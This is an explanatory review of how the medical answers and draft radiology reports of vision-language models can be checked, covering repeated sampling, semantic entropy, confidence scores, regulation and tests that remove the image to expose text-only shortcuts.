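# Checking the medical outputs of vision-language models: repeated sampling, self-checks, confidence scores and outside evidence

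## What does it take to check a model's medical answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers and companies are developing VLMs to answer written questions about X-rays, scans and pathology slides, suggest diagnoses, and draft reports for radiologists to sign. The text can be fluent even when it is wrong, so clinicians need a way to check it before acting on it. The available checks test different things and miss different errors. One can ask the model the same question several times, ask it to judge or explain its own answer, or attach a confidence score. One can also compare the answer with the image, the patient's other tests, published literature or a second model's answer.

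### From image to text

Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, describe four overlapping designs. One that suits question answering and report drafting joins an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots. The encoder turns the image into embeddings, lists of numbers that the language model can combine with words. The language model uses these and the prompt (the question, and often a case history) to produce its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the encoder loses a hairline fracture, no later step can recover it from the image.

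At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. Chat systems usually sample the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same image and question can produce different answers. Suppose a draft reads "small effusion at the", and the probabilities for the next token are 60% for "right", 30% for "left" and 10% for "lung". Three draws in ten will put the fluid on the left. A setting called temperature changes these odds. At a temperature of 0.5, "right" rises to 78% and "left" drops to 20%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, which makes the answer consistent, but that token may still name the wrong side. Each chosen token also becomes input for the next step, so once a report has put the effusion on the left, it tends to keep it there.

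Training accounts for some of the fluent mistakes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, give the standard objective for models that generate text from images. Training minimises

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the image, yₜ is the next token of the reference text and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The sum falls as the model gives more probability to the reference wording. As Tang and colleagues point out, this does not directly penalise a plausible finding that the image fails to support. A model can lower the sum a good deal just by learning how reports usually run.

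A model may give the clinician a short answer, a diagnosis or a whole draft report. Most benchmarks in this field use short answers, a task known as medical visual question answering (medical VQA). Much of the commercial effort is going into draft reports, though several such tools are still awaiting authorisation in the United States. According to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company Aidoc a "breakthrough device" designation for a feature that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale.

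Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The software drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the clinical history, and a radiologist edits and approves every draft. In the company's pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In its internal validation, they contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither figure measures how many false findings the drafts contained, and radiologists may have saved some of the time by checking less. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA has cleared at least one chest X-ray product derived from a foundation model (a large network pre-trained on broad data), but the clearance is for detecting and locating abnormalities,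 not drafting reports.

### Correct, grounded, justified

Three questions about an output are easily confused: whether it is correct, whether it is grounded in the image, and whether the clinician can justify acting on it. A correct answer matches the truth about the patient or, in practice, the best available reference, such as a later scan or the agreement of several radiologists. A grounded answer depends on what the image shows, not only on the wording of the question or the case history. A clinician can justify acting on an answer if the reasons available at the time meet the standard of care and others can inspect them.

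A patient has fever, a cough and crackles at the base of the right lung. The clinician gives a VLM the chest X-ray and these notes, and it answers right lower lobe pneumonia, which a CT scan confirms the next day. Someone then replaces the X-ray with a healthy person's, keeps the notes, and gets the same answer. The original answer was correct but probably not grounded in the X-ray, since the notes were enough to produce it. The clinician may still have been justified in prescribing antibiotics, because fever and crackles are decent grounds for them. But the model's answer only restated the notes, so treating it as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

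An answer can also be grounded, in that it changes with the image as it should, and still be wrong. For example, the model may diagnose an infection when the white patch on the film is a collapsed segment of lung. Antibiotics might still be a defensible choice until more tests come back.

Benchmark accuracy measures correctness, so it does not establish grounding. Tang and colleagues use "grounding" in a related but more local sense, to mean the finest link between image and text that a study documents. Their scale runs from matching a whole examination to a text, to matching a single view to a sentence, then a region to a phrase, and finally to individual pixels. They also warn that attention weights, which record how strongly a model's computation draws on each part of its input, do not by themselves show that a generated statement is faithful to the image.

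Checking whether an answer is justified takes still more work. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo divides the checking of a referenced answer into three steps: whether the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, whether the model has interpreted them properly, and whether the conclusion follows for this particular patient. Looking up a citation is straightforward, but judging the conclusion may mean rebuilding the whole argument, in which case the model may have saved little work. The clinician also can't rely on the model's stated reasons alone, because the model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer. The explanation may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what determined the answer.

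### Kinds of error

Most mistakes in an image answer or a draft report fall under one of these headings:

- An invented finding, such as a lung nodule that is not on the film.
- A missed finding, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that is on the film and absent from the draft.
- A wrong side or location, as with the effusion moved from right to left.
- A wrong measurement, say an 8 mm nodule reported as 18 mm, which can change what happens to the patient next.
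- A wrong inference from a correct finding, as when the draft describes a white patch accurately and then attributes it to the wrong disease.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. If the model invents a nodule, a reader can check the sentence describing it against the image. If it misses a pneumothorax, the reader can find it only by searching the film as if there were no draft. A careful look at the image may not reveal a wrong inference, because the description is accurate, and it may take a blood test or an earlier scan to expose the error. A single report can contain several of these errors among a dozen true statements, so it makes more sense to judge whether each statement is correct than whether the whole report is.

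### Scoring a check on 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Some check then passes or flags each answer without access to the reference answers, with this result:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All answers | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The check judges 78 of the 100 answers correctly, two fewer than if it passed every answer. It passes 14 of the 20 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 70%. Of the 86 answers it passes, 14 are wrong, so a clinician who trusts the check faces an error rate of about 16%, down from 20% with no check.

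That 16% depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If the model had been right only half the time and the check had behaved the same way, it would have passed 45 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. The false acceptance rate would still have been 70%. Readers therefore need both numbers, and they also need to know how the starting accuracy was measured. In 18 of the 32 ultrasound studies that Tang and colleagues reviewed, they could not tell whether the researchers had kept each patient's or examination's data on one side of the split between development and testing.

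Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of right answers the check passes and the share of wrong answers it flags. Here the check passed 72 of 80 right answers (90%) and flagged 6 of 20 wrong ones (30%), so its balanced accuracy is 60%. Passing every answer would score 50%, as would tossing a coin.

Many checks give each answer a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Making such estimates without the reference answer is called correctness prediction. Its usual measure is discrimination, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If "passed" counts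 as a high score and "flagged" as a low one, the right answer scores higher in 432 pairs, lower in 112 and the same in 1,056, which gives an AUROC of 0.60.

Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If the check attached "95% sure" to each of the 86 answers it passed, it would be overconfident, because only 84% of them are right. But well-calibrated scores aren't always useful. Giving all 100 answers a score of 80% would match the overall accuracy exactly but wouldn't help pick out the wrong ones.

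Coverage is the share of answers that a clinic could accept without review at a chosen limit on error. If the limit is 5%, the pass-or-flag check has zero coverage, because 16% of the answers it accepts are wrong. With a graded score, the clinic could accept only the highest-scoring answers. If the top 40 of 100 answers included only 2 wrong ones, coverage would be 40%, and people would have to review the other 60.

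### Why the clinician has to check

US state medical boards license and discipline physicians but do not regulate software. The House of Delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which has members from all 70 state medical and osteopathic boards, adopted the federation's AI policy in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The document is a set of recommendations to the boards, not a statute. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. Following the software without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well.

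FSMB extends this to "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. The physician should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care, but need not explain the computation step by step. Interpreting how a VLM reached its output is hard because the model's own explanation may not be faithful.

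A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. One criterion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A VLM intended to interpret X-rays for diagnosis fails the image criterion, so it still counts as a medical device.

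The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) compares two versions of a radiology program. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report summary with a diagnostic recommendation. If the same software also generates the findings from the image, it stays under FDA oversight because it fails the image criterion.

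Clinicians still have a duty to check a model's answers when the device is regulated, because clearance concerns how a product performs for its intended use, not whether today's answer about this patient is right. The rules for generative devices are also unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper with 26 questions, which is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). One option the FDA is considering is to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). That would leave more errors for users to find.

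Leaving the check to the user can fail because of automation bias, which FDA describes as the human tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. The user may act on a finding the model invented or fail to act on one it missed. Ashoo cites recent studies in which clinicians often overlooked errors in AI-generated medical text.

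### Checks with the model and checks against other evidence

Some checks need only the model itself. Self-consistency means sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common, or using the amount of agreement as a sign of reliability. Self-verification means asking the model whether an answer it gave is correct. The model's written explanations and confidence scores based on its own probabilities are also checks of this kind. These checks need few resources and can run on every answer, but they rely on the same image encoder, training data and learned patterns that produced the answer. If the encoder fails to capture a fracture, ten repeated answers and a confident explanation will all be based on the same incomplete information.

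Triangulation compares the output with evidence produced independently of the model, such as a radiologist's own reading of the image, a laboratory result, an earlier scan, a published study or a different model's output. This evidence can also be wrong, but it is less likely to contain the same error. Some sources are more independent than others. A second VLM may have learned from much the same data, and a patient's record is no longer independent once the model has used it as input, as with the crackles in the pneumonia case.

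Suppose the 100 answers also go through a second check, exactly as good as the first, and only those that pass both are accepted. If the two checks err independently, about 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones get through, and the error rate among accepted answers falls from 16% to 13%. If the second check errs on exactly the same answers as the first, the 14 wrong answers that passed the first check also pass the second, and the error rate stays at 16%.

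## Does repeating the question reveal wrong answers?

The simplest check is to send the model the same image and question again. Because chat systems sample their output, the second answer may differ from the first, and if the two conflict, at least one is wrong. Researchers can take the most common of several answers, a method called majority voting, hoping it will be right more often than a single answer. They can also treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In medical studies so far, voting has rarely improved the answers much, but disagreement has identified some of the wrong ones.

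### Majority voting

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for text-only models working on arithmetic and commonsense problems. First, the user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The software then samples many such outputs, instead of always choosing the most likely token. Finally, it sets the reasoning aside, counts the final answers and returns the answer a that maximises

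Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 if it is not. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which bring most of the gain.

Their explanation is that a problem with one right answer can usually be solved correctly in several ways, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different wrong answers. That is plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes vary, but less so for an X-ray, because every line of reasoning relies on the same image encoder and can therefore miss the same finding.

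Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the model's most common answer come out more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of its runs. The majority answer from 21 runs will then be right 83% of the time. If the model gives the right answer in only 40% of its runs, the majority answer will be right just 17% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would be 50% with or without voting.

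### Measuring disagreement

Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed on the most common answer, and they proposed low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. There are several ways to measure this uncertainty. If a model answers a five-option question 20 times and chooses A 12 times and B 8 times, one measure is the share of samples that chose A, which is 60%.

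The majority share is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

Shannon entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. It is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples that chose option i. Here H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. It would be zero if all 20 answers agreed and log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, if they were spread evenly over the five options. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a normalised consistency score of 1 − 0.97/2.32, or about 0.58, where 1 means complete agreement. If the eight minority answers had instead fallen evenly on the four other options, the majority share would still be 60%, but the consistency score would drop to 0.24.

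A hybrid score combines how often the model gives each answer with the confidence stated in its responses. Suppose the prompt asks for a confidence percentage with every answer, and in 20 answers the model chooses A 12 times, averaging 80%, and B eight times, averaging 90%. Multiplying each option's count by its average confidence and dividing by 20 gives 48 for A and 36 for B. The higher figure, 48, is the Top Weighted Score. The weighting can change which answer wins. If the model had averaged only 50% on A, A would score 30 and B would win with eight votes.

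These numbers show how the model tends to answer for this image, but none of them is the probability that the answer is right. The 20 samples are independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, not 20 independent readings of the image.

### Ninety-four ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. The cases had a median of four images, and each included a line or two of clinical text. GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-4o answered every case 20 times. All except GPT-4o, an older model, generate extended reasoning before they answer. The society's subscribers, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on the same cases.

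Voting significantly raised accuracy for only one model, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which went from 46 right answers on the first run to 52 with a vote across 20 runs (48.9% to 55.3%, P = .01). GPT-5 went from 63 to 64 and GPT-4o from 41 to 44, while Gemini-3-Pro fell from 70 to 68.

The scores were more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The corrected version of the article gives these AUROC values:

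| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Stated confidence, average | Normalised consistency | Majority share | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

For GPT-4o, agreement among the sampled answers did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance. The hybrid score did, but only narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.75.

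Han and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most reliable of the five because only it reached significance in all four models, but the evidence for preferring it is weak. They devised it after the fact using the same 94 cases, and they note the risk of overfitting. For Gemini-3-Pro, its interval (0.73 to 0.92) overlaps heavily with that of the plain majority share (0.68 to 0.90). For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the confidence stated with the first answer did better than any score that needed 20 runs, although Han and colleagues suspect this was partly sampling luck.

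Calibration also varied by model. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bands by confidence. With the Top Weighted Score, the gap was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for Gemini-3-Pro, 19 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 36 for GPT-4o. A clinician would need to check a particular model's calibration before reading a score of 80 as an 80% chance of being right.

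Voting could do little to help because the models usually gave the same answer on each run. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.73 and 0.80 for all four models. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini-3-Pro's errors were partly systematic, so more runs reproduced them. The quiz format is a further limit, because a clinician asking about a real scan has no list of five options, and free-text answers are harder to count.

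### Free-text answers

"Right-sided pleural effusion" and "fluid in the right pleural space" mean the same thing, but a program that compares only wording would count them as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by computing entropy over meanings. Their software groups answers that entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is, and treats each group as one option. Suppose five of ten answers say "right-sided pleural effusion", three say "fluid in the right pleural space" and two say "left-sided pleural effusion". The entropy is 1.49 bits if the answers are counted by wording, but 0.72 bits if they are counted by meaning, because the split is then 8 to 2.

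The grouping can separate answers that a clinician might consider compatible. "Right lower lobe pneumonia" entails "pneumonia", but not the other way round, so the two go into different groups. Farquhar and colleagues also limited their claim to detecting confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so change from run to run. Models produce other kinds of false statements too.

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 706 image questions, 500 from the public benchmark VQA-Med 2019 and 206 from diagnostic cases in routine examinations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1.0, and each model then judged which of its own answers matched in meaning. The filter withheld any question whose entropy exceeded a cut-off. They calculated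 entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the largest possible value was log₁₀ 15, about 1.18. They scored accuracy on a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

| Model | Entropy cut-off | Questions kept | Share discarded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 29% | 51.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 53% | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 11% | 54.8% | 60.4% |
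| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 29% | 54.8% | 68.3% |

Two of these accuracies differ from those printed in the preprint and the 2026 journal version, which both give 62.9% for GPT-4o at the looser cut-off and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter one. Their figures for the gain and for each dataset imply 65.9% and 68.3% instead.

The filter raised accuracy but still let many errors through. At the stricter cut-off, it passed 79 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 23%, and withheld 110 correct ones. For GPT-4.1, the same cut-off passed 158 of 319 wrong answers, or 50%. A cut-off of 0.3 also allows considerable disagreement. If 15 answers split 9 to 6 between two meanings, their entropy is 0.29 and they pass.

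Much of the gain came from discarding the hard types of question. VQA-Med's questions cover the type of scan, its plane, the organ shown and what is abnormal. The first three types are fairly easy, and they made up 53% of the original questions but 88% of those that GPT-4o's filter kept. Answering only those three types, without repeated sampling, would have given 74% accuracy on 375 questions, close to the filter's 76% on 334. On the abnormality questions, where a clinician would most want help, the filter kept 11 of 125 answers for GPT-4o, of which 4 were right, and 31 for GPT-4.1, of which 3 were right.

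Semantic entropy has a further weakness with images. A model can give the same answer every time because it is relying on the wording of the question, in which case the entropy is low whatever the image shows. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, tried to correct for this by sampling twice. Their software draws ten answers from slightly cropped, rotated or brightened versions of the image, which should not change the diagnosis, and groups them by meaning. It draws more answers from a copy degraded with visual noise and matches up the groups. If P is the distribution of meanings for the original image and P′ the distribution for the noisy one, the method computes

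P* = softmax((1 + λ)P − λP′)

and takes the entropy of P*. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and λ, which Liao and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the comparison counts.

Suppose 90% of the answers to the original image have one meaning and 10% have another. Plain semantic entropy is then 0.47 bits. If the answers to the noisy image split the same way, the adjusted entropy is 0.89 bits. If they split 50–50, which suggests that the original answers did depend on visual detail, the adjusted entropy is 0.65 bits. The adjusted score is therefore a stronger warning when noise doesn't change the split, while plain entropy is the same in both cases.

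In tests with three medical VLMs on four question-answering datasets, the adjustment raised AUROC over plain semantic entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.044. These gains were small, and AUROC differed far more between datasets than between the two methods. With the adjustment, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 on the 200 open-ended questions of VQA-RAD, but only from 0.52 to 0.61 on 7,908 chest X-ray questions from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, where one model did slightly worse than with plain entropy. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, so some of these labels may be mistaken. *VIHD* (2026) extends the idea by intervening on the visual information inside the model, in the layers where that information has the most influence, and reports better detection on three datasets.

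### Draft reports, sentence by sentence

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated sampling to check draft reports sentence by sentence. The report model writes one draft at a low temperature and ten more reports at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the draft, and the software flags any sentence with too little support. Zhang and colleagues used 300 calibration reports to set the threshold, aiming to flag no more than about 5% of correct sentences. For MedVersa, a chest X-ray model, a sentence needed support from at least six of the ten reports to avoid being flagged.

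On 208 test reports from MedVersa, RadFlag flagged 201 sentences, of which 147 were wrong, a precision of 73%. It missed another 375 wrong sentences, so it caught 28% of the errors. Overall, 37% of sentences were wrong, compared with 31% of the unflagged ones. On reports from a second model, RaDialog, it caught 24% of the errors at 71% precision. A flag is therefore a good reason to recheck a sentence, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the sentence is correct.

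The rules for counting support explain some of the misses. Zhang and colleagues count a sentence as supported if another report describes the same finding, even if the severity, size or location differs. They did this because high-temperature reports often get small details wrong, such as the distance from a breathing tube to the point where the windpipe divides. But this rule also lets through wrong measurements and, potentially, wrong sides. A normal finding counts as supported unless another report contradicts it, so "no pneumothorax" passes whenever the other reports do not mention one. The method checks only sentences in the draft, so it can't find an abnormality that the draft omits.

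The share of RadFlag's flags that were correct varied by type of finding. Among MedVersa's sentences about tubes, lines and other devices, RadFlag flagged 54 wrong ones and 9 right ones. Among sentences about the pleura, the lining of the lungs where effusions and pneumothoraces occur, it flagged 9 wrong and 7 right. RadFlag used GPT-4 to flag sentences, and Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge which sentences were wrong by comparing them with the radiologist's report. GPT-4 matched clinicians' judgements on 84% of 547 sentences, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using it for both tasks may have inflated the results.

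The flags may be more useful for sorting whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 wrong sentences, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A department could closely review those 57 reports first, though it would still have to read the rest.

Liao and colleagues also tested their image-adjusted entropy on reports. They turned each claim into a question and sampled answers to it. AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.63 on one chest X-ray dataset and from 0.63 to 0.82 on another, depending on the model that wrote the report.

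### Wrong answers that repeat

The largest comparison of voting and disagreement used clinical and biomedical text, without images. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered evaluation of seven open-weight models. Prompts that asked for more deliberate reasoning did not reliably help. They did significantly better than a plain prompt in 52 of 176 comparisons and significantly worse in 54. Voting over ten samples changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

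Disagreement among the same ten samples was more informative, but how much more varied by task. Its AUROC was 0.73 on LongHealth, which asks about long patient records, and 0.69 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. It was only 0.58 on PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, and 0.56 on a task of predicting where emergency patients would go next. When the models declined to answer the least certain half of the questions, accuracy on the other half rose by about 10 points on LongHealth and BioASQ and by 4 to 5 points on the other two tasks.

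Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the difference to how arbitrary the errors were. On LongHealth, the samples agreed with each other 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong, so a threshold on agreement can help separate right answers from wrong ones. On the emergency task the figures were 83% and 79%. The models repeated their mistakes almost as consistently as their correct answers, and disagreement between samples can't reveal errors that repeat. They recommend using disagreement as a "triage filter, never as a certificate of correctness".

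Their percentages may not carry over to images, but the same failure occurs there. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrongly identified a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero, because all 15 samples had the same meaning. No cut-off would have flagged the error, and running the model 100 times would not have helped, although a different model might have made a different mistake.

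### How to draw the samples

The samples have to come from separate runs. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) used a single prompt that told the model to "Repeat this diagnostic process ten times" and reconcile the results. The paper calls this self-consistency and cites Wang and colleagues, but it is a different procedure. Within one output, every token depends on the text before it, so each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Ten matching diagnoses may only show that the model copied its first one. If the model returns only a final diagnosis, there is no way to count how many attempts agreed or to confirm that it made all ten.

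Across 286 published radiology cases, Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between this prompt, a basic one and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction therefore did not help much, but the study did not test whether separate sampling would have. Although they took three separate samples for every prompt, they used them to account for variation in their statistical analysis, not to vote on an answer.

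Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, describe a version that a clinician can carry out by hand. The clinician writes one detailed prompt, submits it three to five times to get independent outputs, and checks the consensus against guidelines and clinical judgement. Each submission should go in a new chat, because otherwise the earlier answers become part of the input. Liu and colleagues warn that a consensus may still reflect the model's bias. So few runs can also agree by chance. In their example, four of five runs rate a patient with heart failure as high risk. A model that gives that rating only 60% of the time would produce it in at least four of five runs about a third of the time.

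Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more often, as in the earlier effusion example, but adds no information about the patient. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore not valid at another, and the same temperature can have different effects in different models. Zhang and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog to get reports that varied but still read sensibly. Wienholt and colleagues found that the same entropy cut-off rejected far more of GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4.1's, and they recommend setting the cut-off separately for each model. Han and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 throughout because the reasoning models did not allow any other value.

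Repeating the question also takes time and money. In Han and colleagues' study, one GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average. Twenty answers took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens per case, while GPT-4o needed 2 minutes for 20. Running the samples in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the cost. Wienholt and colleagues estimated that their GPT-4o check would take about 6 seconds in parallel and cost $0.72 per question. The 15 answers accounted for $0.11 of this, and the other $0.61 went on 210 comparisons to decide which answers meant the same thing, a step that multiple-choice questions do not need.

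Some newer methods need less computation than repeated sampling. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) describes a score for short answers that takes three passes through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs 20 or more sampled answers and a separate entailment model. Probes trained on a model's internal activations can also replace repeated sampling, but they need data from the task in question. For ordinary sampling, Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for the scores to settle, and point to adaptive schemes that vary the number of runs from case to case. A scheme that stops once the first few answers agree would save computation on easy questions, but it would also stop early when the model repeats the same error every time.

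## Can a model answer steadily without using the image?

A model can give a steady answer using only the text of the question, and repeated sampling can't distinguish that answer from one based on a careful reading of the scan, but changing the image can. Removing the image shows what the model answers from the text alone, and substituting another patient's image shows whether the answer changes with the finding. In tests from 2025 and 2026, leading commercial models kept most of their accuracy on several medical benchmarks after researchers removed the images.

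### How text can supply the answer

A model can sometimes answer correctly from the case history alone. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam question about a 73-year-old man with a brown, rough, clearly bordered skin lesion. GPT-4o correctly answered seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without seeing the photographs. In other cases, the answer options contain a clue, or the finding is so common that "yes" is likely to be correct.

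The usual training objective does little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, their average losses differ by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the entropy of the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is its entropy given both the question and the image. Suppose the film always settles whether the heart is enlarged. If half of the training films show an enlarged heart, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If 90% do, it costs only 0.47 bits. Standard training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in them teaches the model to decline.

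Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, scored individual questions by how much their wording raises the probability of the right answer when the model has no image:

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral question)

The neutral question was "What is the answer?" with the same options. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, this text-only score predicted which questions the medical model MedGemma would answer confidently and correctly when given the image (AUROC 0.68).

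Answers based only on the text are steady because the text stays the same. If the wording alone gives "yes" a probability of 95%, about 19 of 20 sampled answers will be "yes" whatever the film shows, and the model will look confident. Rephrasing the question may change little as long as it still names the finding.

### Rephrase the question, then remove the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combine two tests of each answer. Let f(x, q) be the model's answer to question q about image x, let q₁ … q_K be rephrasings of q, and let ∅ stand for no image. Then

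consistent(x, q) = 1 if f(x, q) = f(x, qₖ) for every k from 1 to K, and 0 otherwise

image-reliant(x, q) = 1 if f(x, q) ≠ f(∅, q), and 0 otherwise

In words, an answer is consistent if no rephrasing changes it, and image-reliant if removing the image does change it. The two tests sort answers into four groups:

| | Changes without the image | Stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every rephrasing | Ideal | Dangerous |
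| Differs for at least one rephrasing | Fragile | Worst |

The flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rephrasing changes the answer, so it covers the Fragile and Worst groups. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it on yes-or-no questions from two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They tested MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, along with versions they had fine-tuned to give the same answer to rephrased questions.

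| Model | MIMIC-CXR: flip rate | MIMIC-CXR: Dangerous | PadChest: flip rate | PadChest: Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% |

Across the ten model-dataset pairs, the correlation between flip rate and the share of Dangerous answers was −0.89. LLaVA-Rad on PadChest had the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, yet 98.5% of its answers were consistent and did not change without the image. Dangerous answers also had lower entropy on average than Fragile ones, so a filter that rejected uncertain answers would tend to keep the Dangerous ones.

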